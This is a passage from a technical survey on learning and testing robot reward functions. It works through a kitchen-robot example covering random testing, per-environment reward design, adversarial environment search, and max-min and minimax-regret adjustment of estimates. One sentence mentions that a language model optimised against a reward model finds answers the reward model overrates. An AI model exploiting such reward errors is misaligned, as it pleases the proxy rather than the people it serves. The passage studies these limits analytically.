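This limit also gives a minimum for average relative reward. If relative reward is at least 0.9 in 90.5% of kitchens and can't be negative in the others, the average is at least 0.81. Average regret has no similar guarantee unless the company knows how large regret can get, because very large regret in one kitchen could outweigh the results in all the others.

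Random tests don't limit the loss in the worst kitchen. If one kitchen in 100 has a wet floor, a random sample of 30 kitchens has a 74% chance of including no wet floors. In that case, the estimate that ignores dryness would pass every test, and the company would correctly conclude that it fails in less than 9.5% of kitchens. The robot would still drive through the puddle in every wet kitchen, and its relative reward there could be close to 0. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which proves that bad instances exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

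The limit also applies only to the distribution that the company sampled. If the company tests the robot in its employees' homes, for example, the limit applies only to homes like theirs.

The company also has to choose its estimate before it sees the test results. Suppose its engineers try 100 estimates on the same 30 kitchens, and each estimate fails in 15% of all kitchens. Each has only a 0.8% chance of passing every test, but if their results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one passes them all. The engineers would then choose that estimate, and its test results would appear to rule out a failure rate above 9.5%, although its true rate is 15%.

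If the engineers choose the 100 candidates in advance, they can correct for this by requiring 77 passes from an estimate, instead of 30, to establish the 9.5% limit. But if they keep adjusting the weights until the robot passes, there is no fixed number of candidates to correct for, and they need to draw new kitchens for the final test.

A real user's true weights are unknown, so the company could ask the user whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable. The limit would then apply to how often the user objects, which leaves out failures the user never sees.

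### A separate reward for each environment

When the robot fails in a test kitchen, the engineers will want to use that kitchen to improve the estimate, and the kitchen then becomes a training instance. They would usually look for one set of weights that works in every kitchen seen so far. This can be frustrating because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one kitchen may spoil it in another.

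In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and their method then combines these rewards. The designer sets the reward weights directly with sliders instead of choosing between paths. The method treats these weights as evidence about the true weights, much as preference learning does with choices.

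It assumes that the designer probably chose weights that produce good behaviour in the environment in question. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes weights v for environment i is proportional to

exp(β · R(Tᵢ(v); w))

where Tᵢ(v) is the path that the planner returns under v in that environment, and R is its reward under w. Here a larger β means a more reliable designer. The method multiplies these probabilities over all the environments to get a distribution over the true weights, and the robot then plans with the average of that distribution.

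Only the path matters in this formula. In the dry kitchen, the rewards (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) count as the same evidence because both make the robot take route B. The designer can therefore ignore any feature that makes no difference in the current kitchen. Ratner and colleagues took the formula from inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats a written reward as evidence.

In one study, 30 people recruited online set rewards for a robot moving through a grid with different kinds of terrain. Each person worked with the same five environments twice, first setting a reward for each one separately and then a single reward for all five. The researchers then measured regret in 100 randomly generated environments. Separate design led to lower regret, took less time, and had a higher average rating for ease and speed (5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design). Practice can't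 explain this advantage, because everyone did the separate design first.

A second study, with 60 people, used a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. It gave similar results. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret in the test environments.

Part of this gain could have come from the statistical inference rather than from designing rewards separately for each environment. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards that people had designed for all five environments at once. This reduced regret in the grid study, but designing them separately still gave significantly lower regret in both studies.

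They then ran three follow-up studies in the grid, with 80 people each. One varied how many different weight vectors would produce the right path. When few would, people took longer to find a suitable reward, but that reward led to lower regret in new environments. The dry kitchen is an example where many weight vectors work, because it did not constrain the dryness weight. Separate design reduced regret significantly when many weight vectors worked in each environment, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when few did.

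Another follow-up varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each environment. Separate design did better than joint design with three or four types, and about the same with two or five. If every environment contains every feature, the designer has to balance all of them each time, so dividing the task doesn't make it simpler. The third follow-up used between three and nine training environments. Separate design led to lower regret overall, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five environments.

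In all these studies, participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that reproduced it. Real designers also have to decide which path they want. Ratner and colleagues gave participants the path because they needed a known true reward to measure regret.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) applies a similar idea to choosing among several proposed reward functions. The method collects a batch of environments the robot has encountered in use, and a person chooses the best reward function for each environment separately. Liampas reports that this gave more accurate results than one answer for the whole batch, since a single reward function is unlikely to be the best of the set in every environment.

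Ratner and colleagues picked their main set of training environments by hand and left open how to choose a few useful ones from a very large collection. Random draws are inefficient if useful environments are rare. For example, if one kitchen in 100 has a wet floor, it takes 100 draws on average to find one.

### Searching for the worst instance

A tester can instead look for the instance where the estimate has the highest regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest that this can bound the error in every instance. It does if the tester knows the true weights, finds the best path under both the true and the estimated weights, and checks every instance, because the largest regret found is then the maximum. However, the bound covers only the instances searched, and Theorem 2 still applies to the rest.

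An incomplete search gives only a lower bound on the worst regret. Even sampling instances at regular intervals can miss the worst case, because regret can jump between neighbouring samples. Suppose that in the wet kitchen the dry route E has features (x, x, 10), while the wet route D still has (9, 9, 0). The estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0) picks D whenever x is below 9, and regret is then 0.4x + 2.4. Regret rises towards 6 as x approaches 9, then drops to 0 just above 9, where the robot switches to the dry route. A tester who tried only 9.2, 9.6 and 10 would find no problem, even though the worst kitchens in the whole family are just below 9.

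If the true weights are unknown, the tester can maximise regret over the feasible set as well. For a fixed estimate and instance, regret is a convex function of the true weights, so its maximum over a bounded feasible set with flat sides is at a corner. In the dry training kitchen, if the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, the corners are (0.375, 0.625, 0), (0.625, 0.375, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0) takes D in the original wet kitchen, where x is 8. Regret is 0 at the first two corners and 10 at the third, so it is at most 10 for any true weights in the set. The actual regret was 5.6.

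This bound can be computed without the true weights, but it assumes the user's choices contain no errors, because one wrong answer could remove the true weights from the feasible set. The bound can also be too high to be useful.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora cite Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as a model for selecting instances, but the adversary in that method only compares behaviours.

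### Assisted Robust Reward Design

A closer model is a method in which a program proposes new environments to a designer. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers rarely get a reward function right the first time. They write one, eventually come across a situation where it fails, and revise it. The program tries to find such situations before the robot is in use. It works as follows:

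1. The designer writes weights that make a simulated car drive well in a starting environment.
2. The program uses these weights to update a probability distribution over the true weights. It applies the same formula as Ratner and colleagues and represents the distribution by 500 sample weight vectors.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random and estimates how much the designer's answer in each would reduce its uncertainty.
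4. It shows the designer the most informative one. The designer revises the weights, and the process returns to step 2.

The designer can either write new weights that work in all the environments so far or write separate weights for the new one.

The program measures its uncertainty by entropy, H, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The expected gain from an environment M is

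gain(M) = H(now) − average H(after the designer's answer in M)

The average is over the answers that the program predicts the designer might give. To save computing time, He and Dragan assume that the designer would answer with the true weights, and they look only one step ahead.

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). In the dry kitchen, the designer would want the robot to take route B under either set of weights, so the answer would reveal little. In the wet kitchen, the designer would want D under the first set and E under the second, so a perfectly reliable answer would reduce the entropy from one bit to zero.

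The program searches for environments where plausible weights would lead to different behaviour, rather than maximising regret, which it can't calculate without the true weights. The current estimate is one of many plausible ones, so it is often wrong in these environments. He and Dragan checked this in simulation by dividing regret in the proposed environment by average regret in the deployment environments. This ratio was higher for their method than for random selection or for choosing the most crowded roads.

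In the simulations, a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. The designer was a program that had known true weights and made random errors. There were about 274,000 possible development environments and 91,000 deployment environments, and He and Dragan measured regret in 500 of the deployment environments. They compared their method with random selection and with a rule that chose the roads where other cars and cones were closest.

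After nine rounds, the weights learned with their method had significantly lower regret than those learned with either alternative, whether the designer wrote joint or separate rewards. Their method also did better than using the designer's latest weights directly. The experiment used only one set of true weights and five or six starting points (the main text and the appendix give different numbers), so it's unclear how much the result depends on this particular user.

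The main difference between the development and deployment environments was that in deployment the other cars started within a narrower range around the robot car, so the experiment tested transfer within the range that the program could search. He and Dragan warn that the robot may fail in unexpected ways if deployment includes situations missing from the development set.

In another study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed rewards to match their own driving preferences. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features. Four rounds of design with three selection methods and three random seeds gave 36 reward designs in total.

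Since the experts' true weights were unknown, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules instead of measuring regret. The rules covered collisions with cars or obstacles, driving off the road, driving too fast or too slowly, uncomfortable movements and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the most informative environments led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. The experts also rated the behaviour their rewards produced in each proposed environment, and their ratings suggested that the method found more failures than the rule based on crowding.

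This is weaker evidence than the simulations because it comes from 36 designs, with no reported significance test for the violation counts. Violations are also only a rough measure of what the experts wanted. For example, a car that follows another too closely breaks none of the seven rules.

None of the cases that the experts rated worst involved a rule violation, though in some the car narrowly avoided a collision. Choosing tests by searching for violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have missed these cases. Crowded roads weren't necessarily informative either, probably because the designer had already dealt with those difficulties in earlier rounds. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

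The method doesn't guarantee a limit on regret. The environments it selects can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because it selects them for being informative, so He and Dragan measured regret in a separate random sample. A company could do the same, using selected environments to improve the reward estimate and new random ones to measure how often it fails.

### Choosing a small test set

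Testing every candidate on every instance can take a lot of time, especially if a person has to judge the results. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) introduces RPOSST, a method for choosing a few test cases whose combined score is close to the score from a large pool. The paper uses it to compare policies. A reward estimate combined with a planner also defines a policy, so the same method could compare reward estimates.

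The method starts with a table of results, where Aᵢⱼ is the score of policy j in test case i. The score on the full test is a weighted average over all the cases. The small test has only a few cases with weights of its own, and its error for policy j is

| (small-test average of Aᵢⱼ) − (full-test average of Aᵢⱼ) |

A small test with a low average error may still be misleading for a policy that someone develops later. It may also be unclear how much weight each case in the full test should have. Morrill and colleagues therefore treat choosing the small test as a two-player game. The first player chooses the test cases and their weights. The game then draws N combinations of a policy and a set of full-test weights, and the opponent picks the k combinations where the small test has the largest errors. The first player tries to minimize the average of these k errors.

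If k is 1 and N is 100, the small test has to be accurate even for policies that are unusually hard to judge, while only the average error matters if k equals N. The first player improves the weights over many rounds, and Morrill and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best possible one. In the version used for their experiments, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

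The experiments with RPOSST used a simple game about overtaking, results from two computer poker competitions and the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In each domain, the test cases were opponents. Some policies were left out when the test was chosen, and the test's error was measured on those policies. With two test cases and 20% of the policies left out, RPOSST did about as well as or better than every alternative, especially on the largest errors.

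The method's advantage was largest in the 2017 poker data. In the overtaking game, a simpler method that minimises the largest error but gives both cases equal weight did equally well. When the racing score included a penalty for collisions, errors were higher and similar across all the methods.

In the ordinary racing test, the pool contained 46 opponents. RPOSST reduced it to two, and chose the same pair in 90% of 100 runs. One was a strong opponent that won about half of its races. The other was weak and lost to the best policies almost every time, but it separated the worst policies from the rest. Testing against these two identified the same three strongest policies as testing against all 46. As with the crowded roads, testing on the hardest cases alone would have been less informative.

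The guarantee is narrower than the one Wilde and Alonso-Mora hoped for. It limits the difference between the small and full tests, but not the regret of any policy. If the pool contains no wet kitchens, a small test can match the full one perfectly and still miss the problem with puddles. The guarantee also extends to new policies only if the policies used to build the test represent them well. Morrill and colleagues therefore recommend building the test with a varied mix of good and bad policies.

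RPOSST requires someone to start by running every policy in the first group on every test case in the pool, so it saves effort only if the company will test many more candidates later. To apply it to reward estimates, the company would also need to know the true reward or have people score each result.

### Unrealistic instances

An adversarial search may find instances that would never occur in practice. He and Dragan acknowledge that some of their environments are unlikely, such as those where another car drives into an obstacle. Changing the reward estimate to handle such a case could make the robot perform worse in ordinary ones.

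Research on computer networks offers two ways to deal with this. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searches for network conditions where a congestion control protocol, which decides how fast a computer sends data, performs badly. An unrestricted search could cut the connection, which would make every protocol fail. *AdvNet* therefore limits bandwidth and delay, and compares the protocol with a reference, such as another protocol under the same conditions. Regret already includes such a comparison. If a kitchen has only bad routes, the user's best route is also bad, so regret is low.

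Whether a test exposes a weakness can depend on the reference used. When Ahmed and colleagues tested how well a protocol called BBR balances speed and delay, only 6 of the 16 other protocols exposed a large weakness as the reference. A similar problem can occur in reward learning if the planner fails to find the user's best path. The estimate's path is then compared with a path worse than the user's best, so its regret appears lower than it is.

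Unusual instances can still reveal real faults. In one search, Ahmed and colleagues found a bug in the Linux kernel that stopped BBR from sending data after a sudden drop in delay. In another, they found conditions in which BBR slowed down and didn't recover, a problem its developers acknowledged. They recommend using adversarial tests together with realistic ones.

Unusual instances pose another problem in reward learning because the user may have no clear preference about them. Someone who has never considered how a robot should cross a flooded kitchen may answer almost at random. Tests with simulated users don't reveal this problem, because a simulated user's weights determine a definite answer for every instance.

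### The cost of searching

He and Dragan's method solves a separate planning problem for each combination of candidate environment and sample of the weights. With 500 samples and 64 environments, that is 32,000 problems per round, and the program took about four minutes to propose an environment. At their fastest planning speed, about 158 paths per second, checking all 274,000 development environments against the 500 samples would take about ten days per round. If the true weights were known, two paths per environment would be enough, and the whole search would take about an hour.

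These times depend on a very simple simulation that can plan hundreds of paths at once. Training a new policy for each combination would take far longer, and He and Dragan describe combining their method efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

A limited search can also give false reassurance. Ahmed and colleagues compared two ways of describing network conditions, using the same protocols, search algorithm and running time for both. With their own description, the search found conditions where the protocol BBR fell 79% short of the maximum possible speed. With the alternative, which specifies the moments when the network can deliver a packet, the largest shortfall found was 14%. Increasing the number of these moments from 25 to 100 reduced the largest shortfall found to 6%, because the search had more possibilities to cover in the same time.

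BBR was equally vulnerable in every case, and only the quality of the search differed. A low worst-case regret may therefore mean either that the estimate is good or that the search was poor. One way to tell is to run the same search on an estimate with a known fault, such as the one that ignores dryness, and see whether it finds the fault.

More sophisticated searches don't always improve much on random ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the worst conditions found so far, scored 23% higher on average than random generation. Two other search methods performed about as well as the genetic algorithm.

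### Inflated worst cases

When measurements are noisy, the instance with the highest measured regret probably has a lower true regret than its measurement. Suppose 100 kitchens all have a true regret of 1, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.25 on average.

Ahmed and colleagues had this problem because the same protocol can perform differently each time it runs under the same conditions. When they retested the conditions with the highest score, the new score was significantly lower on average. They now reserve the last 10% of the running time for retesting. They take the 25 highest-scoring conditions, test each again and discard the half with the lowest average scores. They repeat this until no more than five remain, then spend the rest of the time testing those. They then run a separate test on the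 winner and report that result, because even the retest scores influenced the choice.

Retesting improved the final result more than spending the same time on further searching, but reserving more than 10% of the time for retesting was less effective.

Noise isn't a problem for a simulated robot with exact planning and known weights, because its regret is the same every time. Noise becomes a concern when people rate the behaviour or when the robot's movements vary.

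Retesting doesn't help if the error is in the reward used to measure regret, because the error will be the same each time. Suppose a company has no access to the true reward and uses a larger reward model in its place. A search for high regret will tend to find instances where that model is wrong, just as a language model trained on a reward model finds answers that the reward model overrates. Someone needs to ask the user about the selected instance to find out whether the estimate has failed.

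## Post-processing the estimate with a bi-objective max-min problem

Testing can reveal that an estimate fails in some kitchens, but it doesn't fix the estimate. As a third remedy, Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest changing the weights after learning, without asking the user anything more. They reason that an estimate can earn a high training reward even with inaccurate weights, which leaves room to adjust them. The two objectives are to keep the old estimate's training reward and to maximize the worst-case reward in the test instance. The second objective is a max-min problem.

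The proposal is a few sentences long and contains no formulas. Researchers have tested related methods, but no one appears to have published a trial of this exact procedure. There is more than one way to fill in the details, and the choices affect which route the robot takes.

### From the proposal to a procedure

Write ŵ for the old estimate, v for the new one and w for the user's true weights. Let T_train(v) and T_test(v) be the paths that the planner returns under v in the two instances. Taken literally, the first objective is

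w · φ(T_train(v)) ≥ w · φ(T_train(ŵ))

We cannot check this inequality because the true weights w are unknown. The simplest substitute is to require that v and ŵ give the same path in training, T_train(v) = T_train(ŵ). The user's training reward is then unchanged for any w.

The second objective needs a set of possible true weights to take the worst case over. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that two reward functions that would produce similar behaviour in the training environment should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. Their paper is about rewards that people write by hand, but the argument also applies to a learned estimate that did well in training. The feasible set is then

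W = all w with w · φ(T_train(ŵ)) ≥ w · φ(T) for every training path T

In the dry kitchen, this is the same set that the user's choices gave, because the user preferred route B to both A and C. The new estimate is the v in W that maximises

the minimum over w in W of w · φ(T_test(v))

With a short list of routes, we can solve this by hand:

1. Find the training path under the old estimate and work out W.
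2. List the paths available in the test instance.
3. Calculate the lowest reward that each path could earn for any weights in W. Reward is linear in the weights, so it is enough to check the corners of W.
4. Take the path with the highest of these lowest rewards, and look for weights in W that make the planner choose it.

Requiring v to be in W keeps the robot's training behaviour the same. Restricting w to W means assuming that the robot's training path really was the best one for the user.

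A real robot may have infinitely many paths to list in step 2. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) describes a way to compute a finite set of paths such that, for any weights, the best path in the set comes within a known error of the true optimum. This set would help with step 2, but it could leave out some cautious compromises, because the method approximates the best path for each weighted sum and a compromise may not be the best path for any weights.

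The worst-case weights could also be chosen separately for each step of a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider both versions and point out that the stepwise one is more conservative. Suppose the first half of a path scores (10, 0) on two features, the second half scores (0, 10), and any non-negative weights that sum to 1 are possible. The whole path then has a reward of 10 under any of these weights. If the weights can change halfway, the worst-case reward for each half is 0. A user has only one set of weights, so the whole-path version is closer to what Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe.

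### A new estimate for the wet kitchen

The old kitchen estimate, (0.5, 0.5, 0), gives dryness no weight, so the robot drives through a puddle. In training, the robot takes route B under this estimate. Since the weights must also be non-negative and sum to 1, W has the same three corners as before. The table gives the reward at these corners for the two test routes, D (9, 9, 0) and E (8, 8, 10).

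| Route | Weights (0.375, 0.625, 0) | Weights (0.625, 0.375, 0) | Weights (0, 0, 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, wet | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| E, dry | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

E guarantees a reward of 8 and D guarantees none, so E is the max-min choice. One suitable new estimate is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which gives E a score of 8.4 and D a score of 7.2. In training, B still scores highest, at 7.6, against 6.8 for A and C. The user's true reward rises from 3.6 to 9.2 in the wet kitchen and stays the same in the dry one.

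If the user does ignore dryness, this caution lowers the reward by 1, because the robot takes E, which earns 8, instead of D, which earns 9. If the user cares only about dryness, the new estimate raises the reward by 10.

Many other estimates would do equally well, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), because the worst-case reward depends only on the path. Weights on the edge of W may not. For example, the weights (0, 0, 1) belong to W but give all three training routes a reward of 10, so the planner might take A or C. One solution is to judge a reward function by the worst of the paths it ranks joint first, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

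Averaging the weights in W is another way to repair this estimate. If they are all equally likely, their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which also leads the planner to B in training and to E in the test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with the average weights is the same as maximising expected reward. The two methods disagree when the safe route is much worse in other respects. Suppose the dry route is very slow and tight, with features (1, 1, 10). Under the average weights it earns 4 and D earns 6, so the robot drives through the water. Max-min takes the dry route, because it guarantees a reward of 1 and D guarantees 0. For a user who ignores dryness, the dry route earns 8 less than D. Whether max-min's choice is sensible depends on how likely such users are, which isn't part of the max-min calculation.

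### Strict priority or a tolerated training loss

Requiring exactly the same training path gives the first objective strict priority, so no improvement in the test can justify any loss in training. With a finite list of routes, a weighted sum of the two objectives gives the same answer if the weight on training reward is large enough. But *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) reports that in continuous domains, no way of combining several objectives into one score can recover the strict-priority solution.

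The alternative is to tolerate a training loss of up to t. Because W has two uses, there are two ways to do this, and they have opposite effects on the guarantee.

The first is to allow for the possibility that the robot's training path was slightly worse than the user's best. For example, the estimate (0.26, 0.14, 0.60) is very close to the true weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), but it leads the robot to take A in training when the user prefers B by 0.4. If W includes only weights that make A the best route, it leaves out the true weights, and the worst case no longer covers the actual user. Including all weights under which A is at most t worse than the best route solves this if t is at least 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli define a similar set for learning from demonstrations, where the expert may be up to t worse than optimal.

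A larger t makes the set bigger, which can only lower each path's guaranteed reward and may change the robot's choice. For example, with the earlier estimate that takes B, a test kitchen might offer the dry routes (11, 5, 10) and (7, 7, 10). With t = 0, their guaranteed rewards are 7.25 and 7, so the robot takes the first. With t = 0.5, the clearance weight can be as high as 0.6875, with a speed weight of 0.3125. The first route's guaranteed reward then falls to 6.875, so the robot takes the second. The right t depends on how well the robot did in training, which nobody can measure without the true weights.

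The second kind of tolerance lets the new estimate change the robot's training behaviour. This can raise the guarantee, because the safest test path may need weights from outside W. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen and say that, as far as they know, no earlier work had looked for a reward function outside the feasible set. Their example has three actions and two possible reward functions, which give the actions rewards of (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The third action is the safest because it earns 0.5 under both reward functions, but neither ranks it first, and under a weighted average of the two it can at best tie for first.

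The same thing can happen in a kitchen. Suppose the test routes are D, G and H, where G is slow but roomy and dry, and H is middling.

| Route | Speed, clearance, dryness | Worst case over W | Chosen by some weights in W? | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (9, 9, 0) | 0 | Yes | 3.6 |
| G | (0, 14, 10) | 5.25 | Yes | 8.8 |
| H | (6, 6, 6) | 6 | No | 6.0 |

H has the best worst case, but for any weights in W, either D or G has an estimated reward of at least 6.5. The planner would take H if the estimate were (0.5, 0, 0.5), but this estimate is outside W because it makes the robot take A instead of B in training. Strict priority therefore leads to G, with a guarantee of 5.25, while allowing some training loss leads to H, with a guarantee of 6.

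The extra 0.75 in the test may not be worth it. Switching from B to A in training could lower the reward by up to 2, depending on the true weights. For the actual user, it lowers the reward by 0.4, and switching from G to H in the test kitchen lowers it by another 2.8.

The training loss matters only if the robot will use its new weights back in the training kitchen. If it can store a separate estimate for each kitchen, it can keep using the old one in the training kitchen. The new estimate then doesn't have to be in W, which is needed only to describe what the user might want.

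### The effect of the feature scales

Suppose the engineers add 9 to every dryness score in both kitchens. The routes and the user haven't changed, and every route gains the same reward for any given weights, so an ordinary planner would behave as before. But D now has features (9, 9, 9), which give a reward of 9 under all weights that sum to 1. E has features (8, 8, 19), which give only 8 if the user ignores dryness. Max-min therefore switches to D, and the robot drives through the puddle again.

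This happens because max-min compares D's reward under one set of weights with E's reward under another. The added 9 is worth 9 to a user who cares only about dryness but nothing to a user who ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a general version of the problem. If the feature scales are shifted so that one option scores zero on every feature, max-min will always choose that option unless another is better under every possible set of weights. They note that the zero points of features are usually arbitrary.

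Their solution is to measure each path's reward relative to a reference point. They consider three: the robot's initial state, the features of its behaviour in training, and a measure of the reward available across all paths. If the reference in the kitchen is training route B, with features (7, 7, 10), then route D becomes (2, 2, −10), with a worst case of −10, and E becomes (1, 1, 0), with a worst case of 0. The robot therefore takes E. Adding 9 to every dryness score would not change this, because the 9 cancels out. But the robot's choice does depend on the reference. If D were the reference, D would score 0 and E would have a worst case of −1, so the robot would take D.

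Minimax regret avoids this choice. It compares each path with the best path for the same weights and picks the path whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes this as a game in which a decision maker picks a policy and an adversary responds with the feasible reward function that maximizes the policy's regret. In the kitchen, the largest regret for D is 10, as calculated earlier. For E it is 1, which occurs when dryness is irrelevant. Minimax regret therefore chooses E, with or without the extra 9.

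| Dryness scores | Worst-case reward, D and E | Max-min choice | Largest regret, D and E | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 and 10 | 0 and 8 | E | 10 and 1 | E |
| With 9 added, 9 and 19 | 9 and 8 | D | 10 and 1 | E |
| In smaller numbers, 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | E | 1 and 1 | Tie |

The last row shows that minimax regret has a similar weakness. If the engineers measure dryness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 and still assume that the weights sum to 1, the largest regret is 1 for both routes. If the dryness scale were even smaller, minimax regret would choose the puddle. Changing the units changes how much a completely dry route can be worth compared with speed, so the same assumption about the weights covers different users. The engineers can avoid this by converting the limits on the weights whenever they change the units, but they still have to decide at the start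 how much a dry floor could matter to someone.

### Paths that no estimate selects

In the example with route H, an estimate outside W could still select the safest path, but sometimes no reasonable estimate can. Suppose three paths have features (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and any non-negative weights that sum to 1 are feasible. Either of the first two paths could have a reward of 0, but the third always has a reward of 4, so max-min chooses it. Minimax regret also chooses the third path, because its largest regret is 6, compared with 10 for the others. But one of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the first two paths always has an estimated reward of at least 5, and a planner that maximises the weighted sum will never choose (4, 4).

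Negative weights such as (−1, −1) would make the planner take this path, but they would also imply that the user dislikes both features. If a path with features (0, 0) became available, the robot would take that instead.

This is a known limitation of weighted sums. A path is Pareto-optimal if no other path is better on one feature without being worse on another. All three paths are Pareto-optimal, but a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal paths whatever the weights. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows this with a robot that has to get past two obstacles and trades off the length of its path against its distance from them.

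They propose that the planner should minimise a weighted maximum of the costs:

cost(T) = the largest of w₁f₁(T), …, wₙfₙ(T), plus ρ · (f₁(T) + … + fₙ(T))

Here f₁ to fₙ are the costs of a path, and ρ is a very small number that breaks ties. In the example, we can use the amount by which each feature falls short of 10 as a cost. The three paths then have costs (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). With weights of (0.5, 0.5), their weighted maxima are 5, 5 and 3, so the planner takes the third path. For every Pareto-optimal path, some weights make this planner choose it.

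The drawback is that finding the path with the lowest weighted maximum on a graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it quickly on large graphs. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) tries to make this practical with a faster search method.

The weights in a weighted maximum don't mean the same thing as those in a weighted sum. If the user's reward is a weighted sum, (4, 4) is never their favourite path. It is useful only as a safe choice for a robot that doesn't know the weights. The weights (0.5, 0.5) in the new planner are therefore settings that produce the cautious path, not a better estimate of what the user wants.

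It may be simpler to keep the whole feasible set and have the robot search directly for the path with the best worst case. This reaches (4, 4) without an estimate that selects it. But it doesn't fit Wilde and Alonso-Mora's description, because it changes the planner instead of the estimate. It is also harder to compute, because standard planning methods rely on a separate reward for each state, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the worst-case reward of a whole path may not split up that way. The corresponding problem for minimax regret is intractable in general, according to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012).

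A robot that repeats the same task could also choose at random. If it takes (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half, its average reward is 5 under any weights, which beats the guaranteed 4. This doesn't help on a single trip, where the user may still get nothing.

Mixing actions also requires the right probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between two actions. The first earns 1 under the first possible reward function and 1 − Δ under the second, where Δ is small. The other earns 0 under the first and 1 under the second. They suggest taking each action half the time. This must be a mistake, because it would lose 0.5 under the first reward function, while always taking the first action never loses more than Δ. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ), which limits the loss to Δ/(1 + Δ).

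### Knowing the test instance in advance

The max-min problem uses the features of the test routes, so the engineers need to know the test instance before they change the estimate. An estimate that is safe in one kitchen may not be safe in another. If the dry route's features were (6, 6, 10) instead of (8, 8, 10), max-min would still choose that route, but the repaired estimate, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), would send the robot through the water, as in the earlier example.

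The planner needs a dryness weight above 3/13, or about 0.23, to stay dry in this kitchen. An estimate of (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) is enough for both kitchens, so engineers who know several test instances can look for weights that work in all of them. But the same estimate fails if the dry route is (4, 4, 10), even though that route would earn this user 7.6 instead of 3.6. The procedure therefore protects the user only in the instances that the engineers included, and Theorem 2, which allows for arbitrarily bad test instances, still applies.

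If the engineers know the test kitchen and can still reach the user, they could just ask whether the user prefers D or E. If the user reliably prefers E, their dryness weight is at least 1/11, and E is at least as good as D for all such weights. One answer would settle the choice and avoid the loss of 1 that caution causes when the user doesn't mind puddles. Post-processing is more useful when the user is unavailable or there are too many new kitchens to ask about.

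Lazzati and Metelli suggest a way to decide whether more feedback is needed. They calculate the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve, and call it the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. In the wet kitchen with routes D and E, this is 1 if the robot has to pick a single route. If a loss of 1 is acceptable, the robot can take E without asking. Otherwise, no choice of weights will help, and the engineers need more information about the user or stronger assumptions.

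Other methods use the new environments earlier, when choosing which questions to ask. In the robot-arm experiment from *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, the learner chose its questions based on which arm would use the reward. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduced CRED, which creates new environments for its questions. It draws several plausible sets of weights, plans a path under each set, and asks the user to compare the paths. As with He and Dragan's method, a question about the wet kitchen would therefore be more informative than one about the dry kitchen.

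Questions can also be about outcomes that no current instance offers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn how people weigh the goals of an organ allocation system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better results after surgery. Because the outcomes a policy can achieve may change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice, they asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes, whether or not any current policy could produce them. They needed about 40 questions per person on average. For the kitchen robot, this would mean asking about puddles while the floor is dry, which is possible only if someone has already thought of dryness as a feature.

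## Experiments and guarantees for worst-case planning under reward uncertainty

The closest evidence on Wilde and Alonso-Mora's post-processing step comes from other methods that guard against uncertainty about the user's reward. None of them adjusts a learned estimate while preserving its training reward, so their results apply only partly to this step. Most leave the estimate unchanged and instead change how the robot plans with it.

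### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. Ratner and colleagues applied its formula to separately designed rewards.

Write φ̃ for the average features of the robot's training behaviour under the written reward. The probability that the true weights are w is then proportional to

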